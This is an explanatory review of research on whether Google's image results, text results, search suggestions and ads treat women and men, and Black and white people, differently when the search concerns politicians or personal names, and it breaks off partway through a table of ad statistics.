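For *Examining the Existence of Google's Search Engine Bias Based on Gender*, Kumar (2026) searched from California in January 2025 for all 535 members of the Congress that had just ended. Each query was the member's name followed by "articles". Kumar counted the photographs on the first page of ordinary Google results, used a program to find the faces and then checked its output by eye.

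Congressmen had an average of 0.65 photographs and congresswomen 0.55. Men therefore had 18 per cent more, but with about 150 women in Congress, the shortfall for women is only about 15 pictures in total. Most members had no photographs, and men and women did not differ significantly in their chance of having at least one. The study appeared in a journal for student research and depends on a single round of searches, so it is weak evidence of a gap. Kumar notes that the design cannot separate the effect of Google's algorithm from that of its users, and that the study "cannot point out the cause".

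## Do text results differ for women and men in politics?

In the text results for candidates in Switzerland's 2023 federal elections, news sites were slightly less prominent for women than for men. The agents that collected pictures of every candidate also saved the text links for each name. Two much larger audits in the United States examined which websites Google shows for politicians' names and whether the results differ by party, but neither reports a comparison by gender or race.

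### Measuring the prominence of news

A simple count of news links would ignore their order, so Rohrbach and colleagues gave each link a weight that depends on its position. The first link counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. A candidate's media source prominence is the weight of the news links as a share of the weight of all the links:

media source prominence = (sum of 1/rank over news results) ÷ (sum of 1/rank over all results)

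Suppose a search returns a newspaper article, then a government page, then another newspaper article. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.33, which add up to 1.83. The two articles account for 1.33 of that, so media source prominence is about 73 per cent. The raw share of news is two links out of three, or 67 per cent. If the government page moved to the top, prominence would fall to 45 per cent and the raw share would stay the same.

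These weights are an assumption about how much attention each link gets. On a page of ten links, the top link holds about 34 per cent of the weight and the last about 3 per cent. Rohrbach and colleagues justify the weights with earlier research on how strongly people favour the top links, but they did not observe anyone looking up these candidates.

To decide which links were news, the researchers matched each website against lists of Swiss and international media. A student assistant sorted the several thousand unlisted websites by hand into news or one of nine other types, such as party sites, candidates' own sites, social media and voting-advice tools. Because this procedure classifies the website and ignores the subject of the page, a newspaper article about a footballer who shares a candidate's name would raise that candidate's score.

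### The Swiss results

Most sources in the text results were government sites or news media. Government sites, which include official election pages, made up 35.1 per cent of the sources three weeks before the vote and 40.0 per cent about one week before it. News media made up 33.7 per cent and then 29.7 per cent. Party websites came third, at 12.0 and then 14.0 per cent.

The table shows differences in media source prominence between groups of candidates, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The model includes gender, party, list position, incumbency and canton, and each figure adjusts for the other characteristics.

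| Comparison | 1 October | 17 October |
|---|---|---|
| Women with men | −3.94 (−4.83 to −3.04) | −2.72 (−3.68 to −1.76) |
| Sitting members with other candidates | +19.1 (+16.3 to +21.8) | +19.9 (+17.0 to +22.8) |
| Social Democrats with SVP | +6.6 (+4.7 to +8.4) | +8.0 (+6.0 to +10.0) |
| Greens with SVP | +3.5 (+1.6 to +5.4) | +5.1 (+3.1 to +7.1) |

On a page of ten links, the October 1 gap between women and men is about what a candidate would lose if a party page replaced a news article in ninth place. The later gap is smaller, about what a candidate would lose if a news article dropped from third place to fourth. Both gaps are clearly different from zero, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the apparent decrease may be noise.

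Two candidates with the same characteristics in the same canton typically differed by much more than four points, since the model's residual standard deviation is 17 points in the first wave and 18 in the second. The gender gap is therefore 0.23 standard deviations in the first wave and 0.15 in the second, about as small as the differences in smiling and emotion in the image results. The gap between sitting members and everyone else is five to seven times as large as the gender gap.

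News is less prominent for women in the preprint's abstract, results section, regression table and discussion, and in the abstract that Rohrbach and colleagues submitted for a conference of the ECPR, a European association of political scientists. One sentence in the preprint's introduction has the opposite result, with more and higher-ranked news links for women, but this is almost certainly a mistake.

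The researchers conclude that Google included more news links for men and ranked them higher. The regression cannot separate these two effects, because media source prominence combines the number of news links with their position. A four-point gap could come entirely from fewer news links or entirely from lower placement. Running the same model on the raw share of news links would show how much of the gap remains when position is ignored.

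### Why the gap could come from coverage or from ranking

If regional newspapers have published ten articles about a male candidate and six about a female candidate from the same party and canton, and Google treats all sixteen alike, more of his will reach the first page because there are more of them. This is source skew. The researchers expected something like it because earlier studies had found that women politicians receive less news coverage.

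If the two candidates each have eight articles of similar quality and age, but Google ranks two of the man's second and third and puts the woman's below her party profile, that is ranking skew. Users' clicks could produce the same outcome, which would be user-driven skew. The audit would record lower media source prominence for the woman in every case.

The wording of users' queries can't directly explain the gap, because the agents typed only first and last names, but users' past behaviour may still have shaped the ranking. Puschmann et al. (2025), in *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors*, combined browsing records with survey answers from 1,863 people in Germany and found that both liking and disliking a popular politician predicted searching for them. Search engines therefore collect more behavioural data on politicians who provoke strong feelings, and few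 of the 5,883 Swiss candidates were well enough known to provoke them.

The incumbency result makes news coverage a plausible cause. Journalists write about sitting members of parliament, and media source prominence was about 19 points higher for them, so the measure seems to depend strongly on how newsworthy someone is. The model adjusts for a seat in parliament but not for other things that attract news coverage, such as being a mayor or running a large company. If men on the electoral lists held more of these positions, they would have more news results even under a neutral ranking. Men might also have more prominent namesakes, which would raise their scores for reasons unrelated to their politics.

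The party results show how hard it is to separate the effect of what newspapers publish from the effect of how Google ranks it. Rohrbach and colleagues expected candidates of larger parties to have more prominent news, but candidates of the SVP, the largest party, had the least prominent news. They suggest that the SVP draws much of its support from rural cantons with small regional newspapers. Some of these may have no digital edition, which would leave Google with nothing to index. Others may publish online but lack the money to tailor their pages to search engines, so their articles would rank poorly.

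Because prominence is a share, it also depends on what else exists about a candidate. A candidate whose only two results are news articles scores 100 per cent, but the same two articles would score 20 per cent in fourth and fifth place, behind a town council page, a party profile and a personal website. A lower average for women could therefore mean that there is more material of other kinds about them, which might leave voters better informed. Rohrbach and colleagues write that it is unclear whether Google's algorithms amplify existing social biases or create distortions of their own.

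Media source prominence also does not measure the content of the articles. Two candidates can have identical scores even if one's articles cover tax policy and the other's cover a divorce.

### The American audits

The largest audit of searches for politicians' names covered the US House of Representatives. For *Searching for Elected Officials*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched for House members daily between 1 September and 31 December 2020, using locations in all 435 congressional districts and Washington, DC. They collected 20.1 million results pages containing 302 million results, or about 380 pages per location per day, nearly one for every House member.

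Seven websites, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64.2 per cent of all the results. The partisan leaning of the results did not differ significantly between Democratic and Republican members. Google favoured local news over national news and reliable outlets over unreliable ones. Searches for the same member on the same day from different places gave similar results. This slightly eases the concern that the agents in the Swiss audit all searched from Zürich, although location could matter more in Switzerland because it has several languages.

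Wan and colleagues report no comparison by gender or race. The description of their replication files, LazerLab's *Google Elected Officials*, lists each member's party and district, a hand-coded score for how relevant the results were to that member, and Google Trends data on how often people searched for the name, but not the member's gender or race.

Both are easy to look up for members of the House, so another researcher could add them. The published files show how often each website appeared at each rank for each name and which websites are news, which is enough to calculate media source prominence. This reanalysis would have two advantages over the Swiss study. Wan and colleagues excluded members whose results were mostly irrelevant, which reduces the problem of namesakes, and the Google Trends data would allow an adjustment for fame. But the House had only about 100 women in 2020, so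 if scores varied as much among House members as among Swiss candidates, the reanalysis could easily miss a four-point gap.

Search results for women and men in the House may include a similar mix of websites, because almost two-thirds of the results come from the same seven sites. The pages themselves could still differ, for example in the wording of Wikipedia biographies, and counting websites would miss that.

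### Politicians' own pages

Wan and colleagues also found that Google clearly favoured pages that politicians control, such as social media accounts, personal and campaign websites, and official pages on house.gov, over news media. In the Swiss results, news media came close behind government sites and well ahead of party sites. One reason for the difference is that every House member has an official page and a staff to maintain it, while most Swiss candidates had never sat in parliament. Another is that the Swiss study put all parliamentary pages in the government category, whoever wrote the text.

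Much of what a voter first reads about a House member probably comes from the member's own office. On a page of ten links, the top three hold about 63 per cent of the weight in the Swiss formula, so an office that runs those three pages largely determines the first impression. If congresswomen's pages emphasised different topics from congressmen's, the results would differ by gender even if journalists and Google treated everyone the same. The politicians' own choices would then be a form of source skew.

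Politicians control the content of their own pages but not where those pages rank. Google chooses to rank an official page above a newspaper investigation, and it could reverse that order. This preference probably helps incumbents most, since a first-time candidate has no house.gov page and may have few followers. It could also reduce the effect of unequal news coverage on women in office while leaving women who challenge incumbents more dependent on journalists. No one has tested these effects by gender.

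The other large American audit found a marked difference between incumbents and challengers. For *Search Media and Elections* (2019), Metaxa, Park and colleagues searched daily for every candidate for federal office in the six months before the 2018 midterm elections, collecting more than 4 million web addresses. More than 3,000 people ran, and 878 reached the general election ballot, according to Stanford News' *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find*.

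The researchers gave each news source a partisan score from earlier Harvard work on about 44,000 Twitter users. Sources that Donald Trump's retweeters shared counted as conservative, and those that Hillary Clinton's retweeters shared counted as liberal. Results for the two parties' candidates had similar scores, but incumbents' results were much less partisan than challengers'. The scoring left out social media, campaign websites and encyclopaedias, which are among the kinds of page that Wan and colleagues later found near the top of search results.

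Metaxa and colleagues analysed partisanship by incumbency and election outcome. They report nothing on gender or race, and co-author Jeff Hancock told Stanford News that "more audits along more dimensions are needed".

Neither audit found a party difference, but that does not make a gender difference unlikely. Party and gender can affect results through different channels, and in Switzerland the gender gap appeared among candidates of the same party.

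### AI-written answers

All three audits used data from before AI-written answers became common in search. Google now often places a summary called an AI Overview above its links, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) put the number of its users at more than 2 billion. In an Australian audit of more than 17,000 results from April to June 2025, Shir Weinbrand of Queensland University of Technology found that nearly half of the political and news searches produced an AI Overview.

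Searches for politicians' names may have changed less than other searches. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports that Google most often declined to write a summary when the search concerned a political figure or a sensitive political topic. Without a summary, the links still matter as they did in 2020 or 2023. The report doesn't compare how often Google declined for women and for men, though this would be simple to check.

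When a summary does appear, media source prominence no longer describes what the user sees, because the formula needs a ranked list and an AI Overview merges several sources into one text. In the Australian audit, the summaries on political issues often had no prominent links to sources within the text. Research that Weinbrand cites also suggests that people are much less likely to click on news links below a prominent summary. An auditor would have to compare the summaries, including which facts about a candidate they contain and how often those facts are wrong.

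Audits of AI answers about elections have multiplied since 2025, but most have not compared answers about women and men in politics. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on questions voters ask, including who is running, and graded the quality of the answers and whether they sent people to the official state website. In Switzerland, Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* describes a collection of tens of thousands of AI summaries from Google and Bing, but they concern a popular initiative, not candidates.

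Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) came closer to a gender audit in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*. Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, they sent neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for" to four search engines and two chatbots and recorded which parties and politicians the answers mentioned. In Europe, the search engines mentioned the far right more often than polls, past results or news coverage would predict. A gender audit would look for the same kind of difference between text results and news coverage. The study sorted the politicians by political family, but the same list could also be used to calculate the share of women.

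*VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) includes only the race of the simulated voter who asks the question. In its American tests of GPT-5 mini, a measure of how often answers mention candidates was 70.9 per cent for a white voter and 72.8 per cent for a Black voter. These figures don't measure how the model treats Black candidates. The benchmark mainly tests whether rewriting source pages makes AI systems mention candidates more. For a user with no stated identity, the two strongest strategies raised mentions by at most 2.6 points on GPT-5 mini and by less than a point on the two other models shown. Campaigns that control their own pages may therefore have less influence over whether a candidate appears in an AI answer than over what a voter reads in a list of links.

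Gender differences do appear in tests of language models outside search. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) tested models on speeches and voting records from the European Parliament. The models often misclassified women members as men and predicted votes less accurately for women speakers. Companies have since replaced these GPT-4o-generation models, and predicting a vote is a different task from describing a politician to a voter.

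*Algorithmic Electability* (2026) changes the candidate's identity directly. Six language models rated 18 invented candidates in repeated sessions, for a total of 540 ratings. The candidates had the same qualifications but differed in sexual orientation, gender identity and how they presented themselves as leaders. Using invented candidates lets researchers hold everything else constant, which no audit of real politicians can do. But the models have no news articles, official pages or Wikipedia entries about these candidates to draw on, and for real candidates a difference could begin in that material.

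## Do search suggestions treat women and men in politics differently?

Studies have found differences between the search suggestions for women and men in politics, but the direction varies. Most of the evidence is German. One analysis found no overall gender difference in how personal the suggestions were. A second found political suggestions lower in the list for women, and a third found more of them for women. None of the three clearly supports the common claim, repeated in the University of Copenhagen's *Female politicians disadvantaged by online prejudices and stereotypes* (2022), that women politicians' names more often bring up less professional suggestions.

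Search suggestions come largely from past searches, so a difference in how they treat women and men in politics is more likely to start with users than a difference in image or text results is.

### How searches become suggestions

Researchers can rarely study real searches because companies seldom release query logs, which can identify users even under pseudonyms. In *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians*, Pradel, Haak and colleagues (2024) therefore used search suggestions as an indirect record of public interest. They collected Google's suggestions in ten countries for 793 politicians, 226 of them women, from January 2019 to December 2020.

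Their example of Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, shows how quickly suggestions respond to events. On 6 June 2019, the suggestions for her name in Germany included "children", "harvard" and "husband". By 20 June, after she had trembled visibly in public, they included "trembles", "sick" and "parkinson". Each list had nine entries, and only "children", "age" and "salary" appeared in both. The two lists contain 15 different entries, so their Jaccard coefficient, the share of entries that appear in both lists, is 3/15, or 0.2.

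Pradel and colleagues calculated the same overlap for each politician's suggestions from one fortnight to the next. Suggestions for women were slightly less stable than those for men, by 0.010 to 0.013, when typical values were around 0.86. In a list of ten, that means roughly one extra change every six to eight months. Searching from the politician's own country lowered stability by 0.139, more than ten times as much. Suggestions for women also varied more across countries.

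The researchers interpret unstable suggestions as a sign that people are searching for more varied information. To check this, they compared suggestions for the politicians whom European parties chose as lead candidates for the 2019 European Parliament election with suggestions for those who sought the role and lost. Suggestions for the chosen candidates changed more, mainly around the election. But the measure does not show whether people were looking for information about a woman's policies or her personal life.

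Search suggestions can also amplify a skew that starts with users, because people click on them and those clicks influence later suggestions. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, describe the case of Bettina Wulff, the wife of former German president Christian Wulff. In 2012 she took legal action against Google because searches for her name brought up suggestions related to "escort" and "prostitution". The publicity led more people to search for those terms and click on them.

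### Personal and professional suggestions in the German parliament

Pradel (2021), in *Biased Political Information in Search Engines and Their Effects*, compared Google's search suggestions for 703 members of the Bundestag, the German parliament. She collected the suggestions daily from the evening of the September 2017 election until March 2019, through a data connection that Google provides.

Pradel counted two kinds of words. Personal words concern family, friends, leisure, the body, sexuality and other private matters, such as "children" or "tattoo". Role words concern work, parties, organisations and political events, such as "ministry" or "election". She took most of them from an established set of dictionaries for text analysis and added others by hand. Her score is:

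score = log((personal words + 0.5) ÷ (role words + 0.5))

Suppose a politician's suggestions contain two personal words and seven role words. Adding 0.5 to each count, which keeps the score defined when one of them is zero, gives a ratio of 2.5 ÷ 7.5, or one-third. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, −1.10. A score of zero means the two counts are equal, and a positive score means personal words are more common.

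The example is close to the average for men, −1.08. The average for women was −1.18, and the difference was not statistically significant, with or without adjusting for party and age. On average, Google suggested about three role words for every personal word for both women and men.

Differences appeared when Pradel let the gender gap vary by party. Women in the right-wing AfD had a much lower ratio of personal to role words than its men. Women in the centre-right CDU/CSU also had a lower ratio, about half the men's, but this gap was significant only after she adjusted for position on the party's electoral list. The adjusted model covers 632 members instead of 703, so the change could be partly due to the members it leaves out.

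Women in the centre-left SPD had a ratio about a third higher than the party's men, though Pradel calls this evidence tentative. Her statistically significant result is the difference between the gender gaps in the SPD and the CDU/CSU, which run in opposite directions. A rough calculation from her standard errors gives an SPD gap of 0.28 with a standard error of about 0.35, so the gap could easily be zero.

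The AfD gap is statistically significant, but it rests on only about ten women, who made up 11 per cent of the party's members of parliament. Their average score was about −3.8. A single list of ten one-word suggestions can't produce a score that low, so Pradel must have added up each politician's suggestions over many days.

Adding up the counts makes the score very sensitive to zeros. A backbencher whose suggestions contained 500 role words and no personal words would score −6.9, which could happen if the only suggestion every day was her party's name. About five such women among the ten would produce the whole AfD gap. Pradel's results held when she adjusted for views of each politician's Wikipedia article, which makes obscurity a less likely explanation. Individual scores for the ten women would show whether the gap is typical of them.

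Pradel suggests that voters may look more closely at the expertise and positions of women in right-wing parties. She cites an experiment in which people looked for more information about competence when a candidate was a woman. Google's filter is another possible cause. Google blocks suggestions about named people that involve "inappropriate sexualization" or expose private information in harmful ways. Pradel counts words about sexuality and the body as personal, so if users typed such queries more often about women, the filter would remove more personal words from women's suggestions. But for this to explain her results, those queries would have to be concentrated on women in two parties.

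The pattern may also change around elections. Pradel compared suggestions for 937 current and former members in the three months before and the three months after the 2017 vote. Women in the CDU/CSU and AfD tended to have more personal suggestions than their male colleagues before the vote and fewer afterwards, though she calls this finding tentative too. The overall gender gap did not change significantly.

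### The same politicians on Wikipedia

Pradel also applied her score to the German parliamentarians' Wikipedia articles, which she collected on 28 January 2019. The table shows women's ratio of personal to role words divided by the ratio for men in the same party, so a value of 1 means no gender difference. The figures come from her models, which adjust for age and list position and, for Wikipedia, also for page views.

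| Party | Google suggestions | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| AfD (right-wing) | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| FDP (centre-right) | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| The Greens (centre-left) | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| The Left (left-wing) | 0.96 | 0.89 |

In both columns, only the AfD and CDU/CSU figures are clearly different from 1. Compared with their male colleagues, women in those parties had less personal Google suggestions but more personal Wikipedia articles.

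The comparison is useful because both sources cover the same people. A gender gap in one source could come from differences in the politicians' family lives, careers or fame. But if right-wing women's private lives simply attracted more attention, both sources should be more personal for them, and if their careers were simply more eventful, both should be less personal. The gaps run in opposite directions, so at least part of the explanation must lie in how each source is produced.

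Volunteers write Wikipedia articles, and sometimes politicians and their staff do too. Pradel cites earlier research which found that someone had removed a past membership of a socialist youth organisation from the article on Thomas Oppermann, an SPD politician, but left in his membership of a conservative group. Right-wing women or their staff may add family details because their voters value traditional families. Other writers may also add them because newspapers cover these women's private lives. Researchers have found other gender gaps on Wikipedia, but the gap in family details depends on party.

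The comparison also makes it unlikely that Wikipedia's text was driving the suggestions, since they would then have been more personal for right-wing women, as the articles were. This points towards users as the cause, but other sites, such as newspapers, could contain a different mix of words, and Google's filter could also be responsible.

Wikipedia and Google's suggestions are also not independent. Google sends Wikipedia most of its visitors, and many people return to Google immediately after reading an article. Pradel points out that readers who find little about a right-wing woman's political work in her article may then search for it. In that case, Wikipedia's emphasis on personal details would cause the professional emphasis in Google's suggestions by changing what users search for. To test this, researchers would need to observe what people search for after reading articles with different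 amounts of personal detail.

### Two studies with opposite results

Haak and Schaer have measured twice how political the search suggestions for German politicians are, and found opposite gender gaps. They published the first study, *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, in 2021 and the second in 2022.

For the 2021 study, researchers collected suggestions from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo twice a day for 34 months. Their main analysis covers 1,227 politicians. Software sorted the suggested words by meaning into three groups, which the researchers labelled personal ("hair", "losing weight"), places ("Cologne"), and politics and economics ("stocks", "Airbus").

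They then gave more weight to suggestions near the top of the list. The first suggestion has a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the tenth 0.29. These weights fall more slowly than those in the Swiss measure of news prominence.

Political suggestions scored an average of 0.70 for men and 0.49 for women, where a list with only political suggestions would score about 4.5. If political suggestions were spread evenly down the list, these averages would correspond to roughly two in ten for a man and one and a half in ten for a woman. By a second measure, which considers only their position, political suggestions appeared about one place lower for women. Both gaps remained after adjusting for party, age and home state.

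The 2021 study supports only part of the common claim. Search suggestions for women in politics were less political than those for men, but they did not include significantly more personal topics such as family or appearance. Haak and Schaer did not test whether the gender gap varied by party, where Pradel found her largest differences.

The 2022 study covered only 55 politicians but far more suggestions for each. Google shows up to ten suggestions for a name, so Haak and Schaer also typed the name followed by each letter of the alphabet, which returns up to 270. They then entered every suggestion as a new search and repeated this through eight levels. "Karl Lauterbach girlfriend", for example, leads to "Karl Lauterbach ex girlfriend". After removing branches that had moved on to other subjects, they analysed 7,919 different suggestions from two days in February 2022.

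This time a larger share of women's suggestions than men's was political. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.045), and gender accounted for 7.4 per cent of the variation between politicians. A smaller share of women's suggestions contained place names, while the share of personal suggestions was almost the same for both.

Both sets of results could be correct because the studies measure different things. The 2021 study covers the suggestions people see when they type only a name, while the 2022 study covers every suggestion they could reach by typing further and weights them all equally. A woman could have "age" and "husband" near the top of her list and dozens of political phrases below them. The 2022 study also included longer phrases, but the 2021 study used only suggestions that were single words or could be shortened to one.

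Haak has since found other evidence that a suggestion's position in the list matters, in a project on 352 US politicians and about 47,000 suggestions from Google and Bing. Biased suggestions tended to appear further down the list, according to *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions*, Bruns's (2025) notes on Haak's conference talk. Bruns mentions differences by party, age and fame, but gives no result for gender.

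The choice of politicians may also explain the conflict. The 2022 sample consisted of federal ministers and their predecessors, the heads of the 16 state governments, and current and former party leaders. Current ministers had a significantly larger share of political suggestions, and the gender comparison did not adjust for office. Half of Germany's federal ministers were women at the time, but only three of the 16 state leaders were. So the women in the sample were probably more likely than the men to be current ministers, which alone would make their suggestions more political.

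State leaders may also attract more searches that include place names. The shares of the three topics add up to 100 per cent, so if men had more suggestions about places, their political share would be lower even if people were equally interested in the politics of male and female politicians.

The 2021 result is the better guide to what most people see because it covers many more politicians over a longer period and adjusts for several of their characteristics. Haak and Schaer could use their existing data to test the effect of depth by comparing the gender gap in the first ten suggestions of the 2022 collection with the gap in the full set.

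### Related searches for American candidates

Google also shows other people's queries at the bottom of the results page, as related searches. Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine (2020), in *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections*, collected these on six different days before the 2018 US midterm elections. They did so for 185 women running for Congress or governor and for 215 challengers in Senate races, including candidates in the primaries.

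The table shows the percentage of candidates in each group for whom a phrase appeared at least once.

| Related search | 185 women candidates | 215 Senate challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | 55% | 19% |
| Facebook | 45% | 21% |
| Wikipedia | 41% | 20% |
| Age | 35% | 15% |
| Endorsements | 30% | not in the top ten |
| Husband | 26% | not in the top ten |

Mustafaraj and colleagues point out that people looked for polls and endorsements more often for the women. Political scientists call these information cues, because voters use them as shortcuts when they know little about a candidate. The researchers also see searches for "age" and "husband" as a sign of the personal scrutiny women face when they run for office.

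However, the second group is a poor stand-in for men. It was chosen by office, not gender, and it includes primary candidates, many of whom had probably lost by October and would no longer have appeared in polls. Neutral phrases such as "Facebook" and "Wikipedia" were also about twice as common for the women, which suggests that people searched for these women more in general. "Age" was 2.3 times as common, only slightly more than "Facebook" at 2.1. The gap was larger for "polls", at 2.9 times, but the primary candidates who had lost could explain that.

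The figure for "husband" has the same problem. "Wife" is missing from the challengers' ten most common phrases, but it could have appeared for up to 15 per cent of them. If the challengers had about half as many related searches of every kind, 13 per cent for "wife" would be proportionate to 26 per cent for "husband". Comparing each woman with a male opponent in the same race would be a fairer test, because both would face the same voters, polls and election date.

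## What is known about race?

There appears to be no published audit that compares search results for politicians of different races. The large audits described so far compare women with men, or one party with another. *Searching for Representation* (2021), another audit of Google searches for members of Congress, is about misleading results. The evidence on race consists of a few notorious search results and some studies of searches that were not about politicians.

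### Why the parliament audits left out race

The 2024 preprint of the parliament study was titled *Finding the white male*, but Rohrbach and colleagues measured race only in the study's experiments. They say they left it out of the audits because they consider it ethically and technically unsound to judge race from photographs, and because most parliaments publish no racial data to compare the results with.

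The first reason is that the researchers define race by self-report. They use the US census category, in which people are nonwhite unless they report being white alone and not Hispanic. A photograph does not show how people report their race, so a member of Congress with Cuban parents could count as nonwhite and look white in every picture. Checking the software's labels by hand, as the researchers did for gender, would not fix this, because the checkers would also be guessing from photographs.

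Other researchers have labelled race anyway. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 audit in which Danaë Metaxa and others paid online workers to label the people in Google's image results for various occupations. White people were even more over-represented than men were.

The second reason matters for a study of 56 countries but not for the United States, where the racial makeup of Congress is public.

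Rohrbach and colleagues write in their published article that search engines tend to under-represent people of colour. They cite a book by Safiya Umoja Noble and an audit that found mostly white figures in search engines' portrayals of artificial intelligence. Neither work measured results for politicians. Gleason and colleagues cite an audit of image searches for migrants that found nonwhite people over-represented. The direction of a racial skew therefore depends on the query, and results on other subjects are a poor guide to results for politicians.

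### The altered picture of Michelle Obama

The best-known case of racism in search results about a political figure concerns Michelle Obama, who was First Lady, not an elected politician. In November 2009, a Google image search for her name could return as its first result a photograph altered to make her look like a monkey. Whether users saw it depended on their browser settings, according to ABC News' *Google Explains Offensive Michelle Obama Image in Search Results* (2009).

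Google first removed the picture, saying that the site hosting it was spreading malicious software. The picture then reappeared on another blog, Hot Girls. This time Google left it in place and put a notice in the advertising space above it that read, "Sometimes our search results can be offensive. We agree."

The notice linked to a letter, which appears in full in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Buys Search Ad For Offensive Michelle Obama Image Result* (2009). In it, Google called search engines "a reflection of the content and information that is available on the Internet". It said that its algorithms used thousands of factors to rank pages, and that neither its employees' beliefs nor public opinion determined the results. It would not remove a page because of complaints or unpopular content, but would if the page broke its rules for site owners, if it believed the law required removal,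 or if the page's owner asked. Google also apologised to anyone the results had upset.

Within days the picture had disappeared from the blog and the search results. The blog's manager had posted an apology, blaming a program that published articles automatically. A Google spokesperson told Boulton, "We did not pull the image" (*The Michelle Obama Google Bomb*, 2009).

All three kinds of skew could have contributed. Someone made and published the picture, which is source skew. But the web also held a vast number of ordinary photographs of the First Lady, so the picture's existence alone does not explain why it came first. Boulton reports that many experts suspected the person who posted it of manipulating Google's ranking, known as Google bombing. The results page also offered a related search for "Michelle Obama monkey", which suggests that people were already typing that phrase. News coverage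 probably brought more searches and clicks, as it did when Bettina Wulff took legal action over her search suggestions.

Google's description of its results as a reflection of the web is incomplete, because Google chose the thousands of factors that it says determine the rankings. The Hot Girls blog also ran on Blogger, Google's publishing service, so Google hosted the source material as well as ranking it. Google's claim that public opinion played no part is hard to reconcile with the 2025 court finding that its ranking learns from users' clicks, although the company may have relied on clicks less in 2009.

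The case shows that a racist picture of a political figure could reach the top of Google's results, but not how common this was. Nobody compared the results for Black and white public figures at the time, and a single incident does not meet the requirement that bias be systematic.

### Noble's argument and the reply that results reflect the web

Noble argues that racist search results follow from commercial and design choices. Her book, *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), grew out of a 2009 search for "black girls." The first page of results was largely pornography, though she had typed no sexual words.

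One cause is money. Google sells advertising space on its results pages, and for years the advertisements beside results for "black girls" were sexual. Companies can also pay specialists to raise their sites in the unpaid results, so sites with money and technical skill behind them can outrank others. Noble told Chamberlain, in *Do Google search results reflect racial bias?*, that this is why it is a mistake to treat the results as a natural reflection of what users want.

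She also blames the people who build search engines. Technology companies employ few Black women, and engineering degrees rarely cover the history of racial stereotypes, so designers may not anticipate or recognise the problem.

Noble's third argument, that Google is responsible for its algorithm, draws on how search results changed after complaints. In June 2016, a Black teenager named Kabir Ali posted a video showing that a Google image search for "three black teenagers" returned police mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures. Google, by Noble's account, called the results an anomaly beyond its control. They later changed. Noble had seen a similar change in the results for "black girls", which pornography stopped dominating about five months after she wrote a magazine article about them.

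Google's 2009 defense, that a search engine finds what people have published, has some force for both of Noble's main examples. Pornographers publish huge numbers of pages labeled with racial terms, and news sites publish mug shots with captions that mention race. An engine that matched search terms to these labels and captions could return both without any rule about race.

Noble's examples of later corrections show that Google could have returned different results from the same web. They do not show whether the skew began in the web or in Google's ranking, because a search engine can correct for either. Google's reply is about where the content came from, while Noble's argument is mainly about who is responsible for putting it on the first page.

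Her evidence consists of searches that she and others picked because the results were shocking. Such searches can reveal failures, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often failures occur. Her queries also name groups, and a search engine has far more choice in what to return for a query such as "black girls" than for a politician's name.

### Advertisements beside Black and white names

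Two studies of searches for personal names come closer to what voters do, since voters look up politicians by name. Both examine the advertisements on the results page, which Google selects by auction rather than by its ordinary ranking. An advertiser chooses the search terms, supplies one or more versions of the ad text and sets the most it will pay per click.

Sweeney (2013) investigated ads from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*. A search for "Latanya Sweeney" returned an ad suggesting that she had been arrested, though the company had no arrest record under that name. Searches for three women named Kristen returned no ads from the company, though it had arrest records for two of the names.

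To test whether this was a pattern, Sweeney took 63 first names given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. Most came from earlier research based on birth records. She then collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names, for instance by searching for "Ebony PhD". Where she found photographs, 88 per cent of the people with Black-associated names looked Black and 96 per cent of those with white-associated names looked white. In autumn 2012 she searched for each full name once on Google and once on the website of Reuters, which also carried Google's advertisements.

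On the Reuters site, 60 per cent of the company's 488 advertisements beside Black-associated names used the word "arrest", compared with 48 per cent of 638 beside white-associated names. The abstract gives much higher figures, 81 to 86 per cent, but only for DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, the three names with the highest rates. Dustin, a mostly white name, was an exception to the pattern, drawing arrest advertisements in 81 per cent of searches on one site and in all of them on the other.

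On Google itself, 92 per cent of the advertisements for Black-associated names suggested an arrest or criminal record, against 80 per cent for white-associated names. The difference in how often the company's advertisements appeared was larger, with 366 beside Black-associated names and 66 beside white-associated ones, though the list had about as many first names of each kind.

Sweeney could not determine the cause. The company might have supplied more arrest texts for Black-associated names, which would be source skew. Or it might have supplied the same texts for all names, and users might have clicked the arrest version more often when the name sounded Black. That would be user-driven skew, because Google gives each version an equal chance at first and then favours the ones that attract clicks. The company told Sweeney that it assigned texts by last name, not first name. In *Online search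 ads expose racial bias, study finds* (2013), a news report on the research, Google attributed such outcomes to advertisers' decisions.

### When rare names give the system less data

Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, tested another explanation by buying search ads themselves. They combined 62 of Sweeney's first names with 14 common last names and removed three combinations that belonged to well-known people. For each of the remaining 865 names, they ran a separate campaign with the same harmless ad for federal government jobs and the same maximum bid of $10 a click. The campaigns ran for six weeks in 2019.

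Google gives an advertisement a quality score, which depends partly on how likely people are to click on it. If the score is too low, Google stops showing the advertisement. But it needs to show the advertisement a number of times before it can calculate a score.

| Averages and shares per campaign | White-associated names | Black-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated searches for the name per month | 13,011 | 4,618 |
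| Times the advertisement appeared | 88 | 13 |
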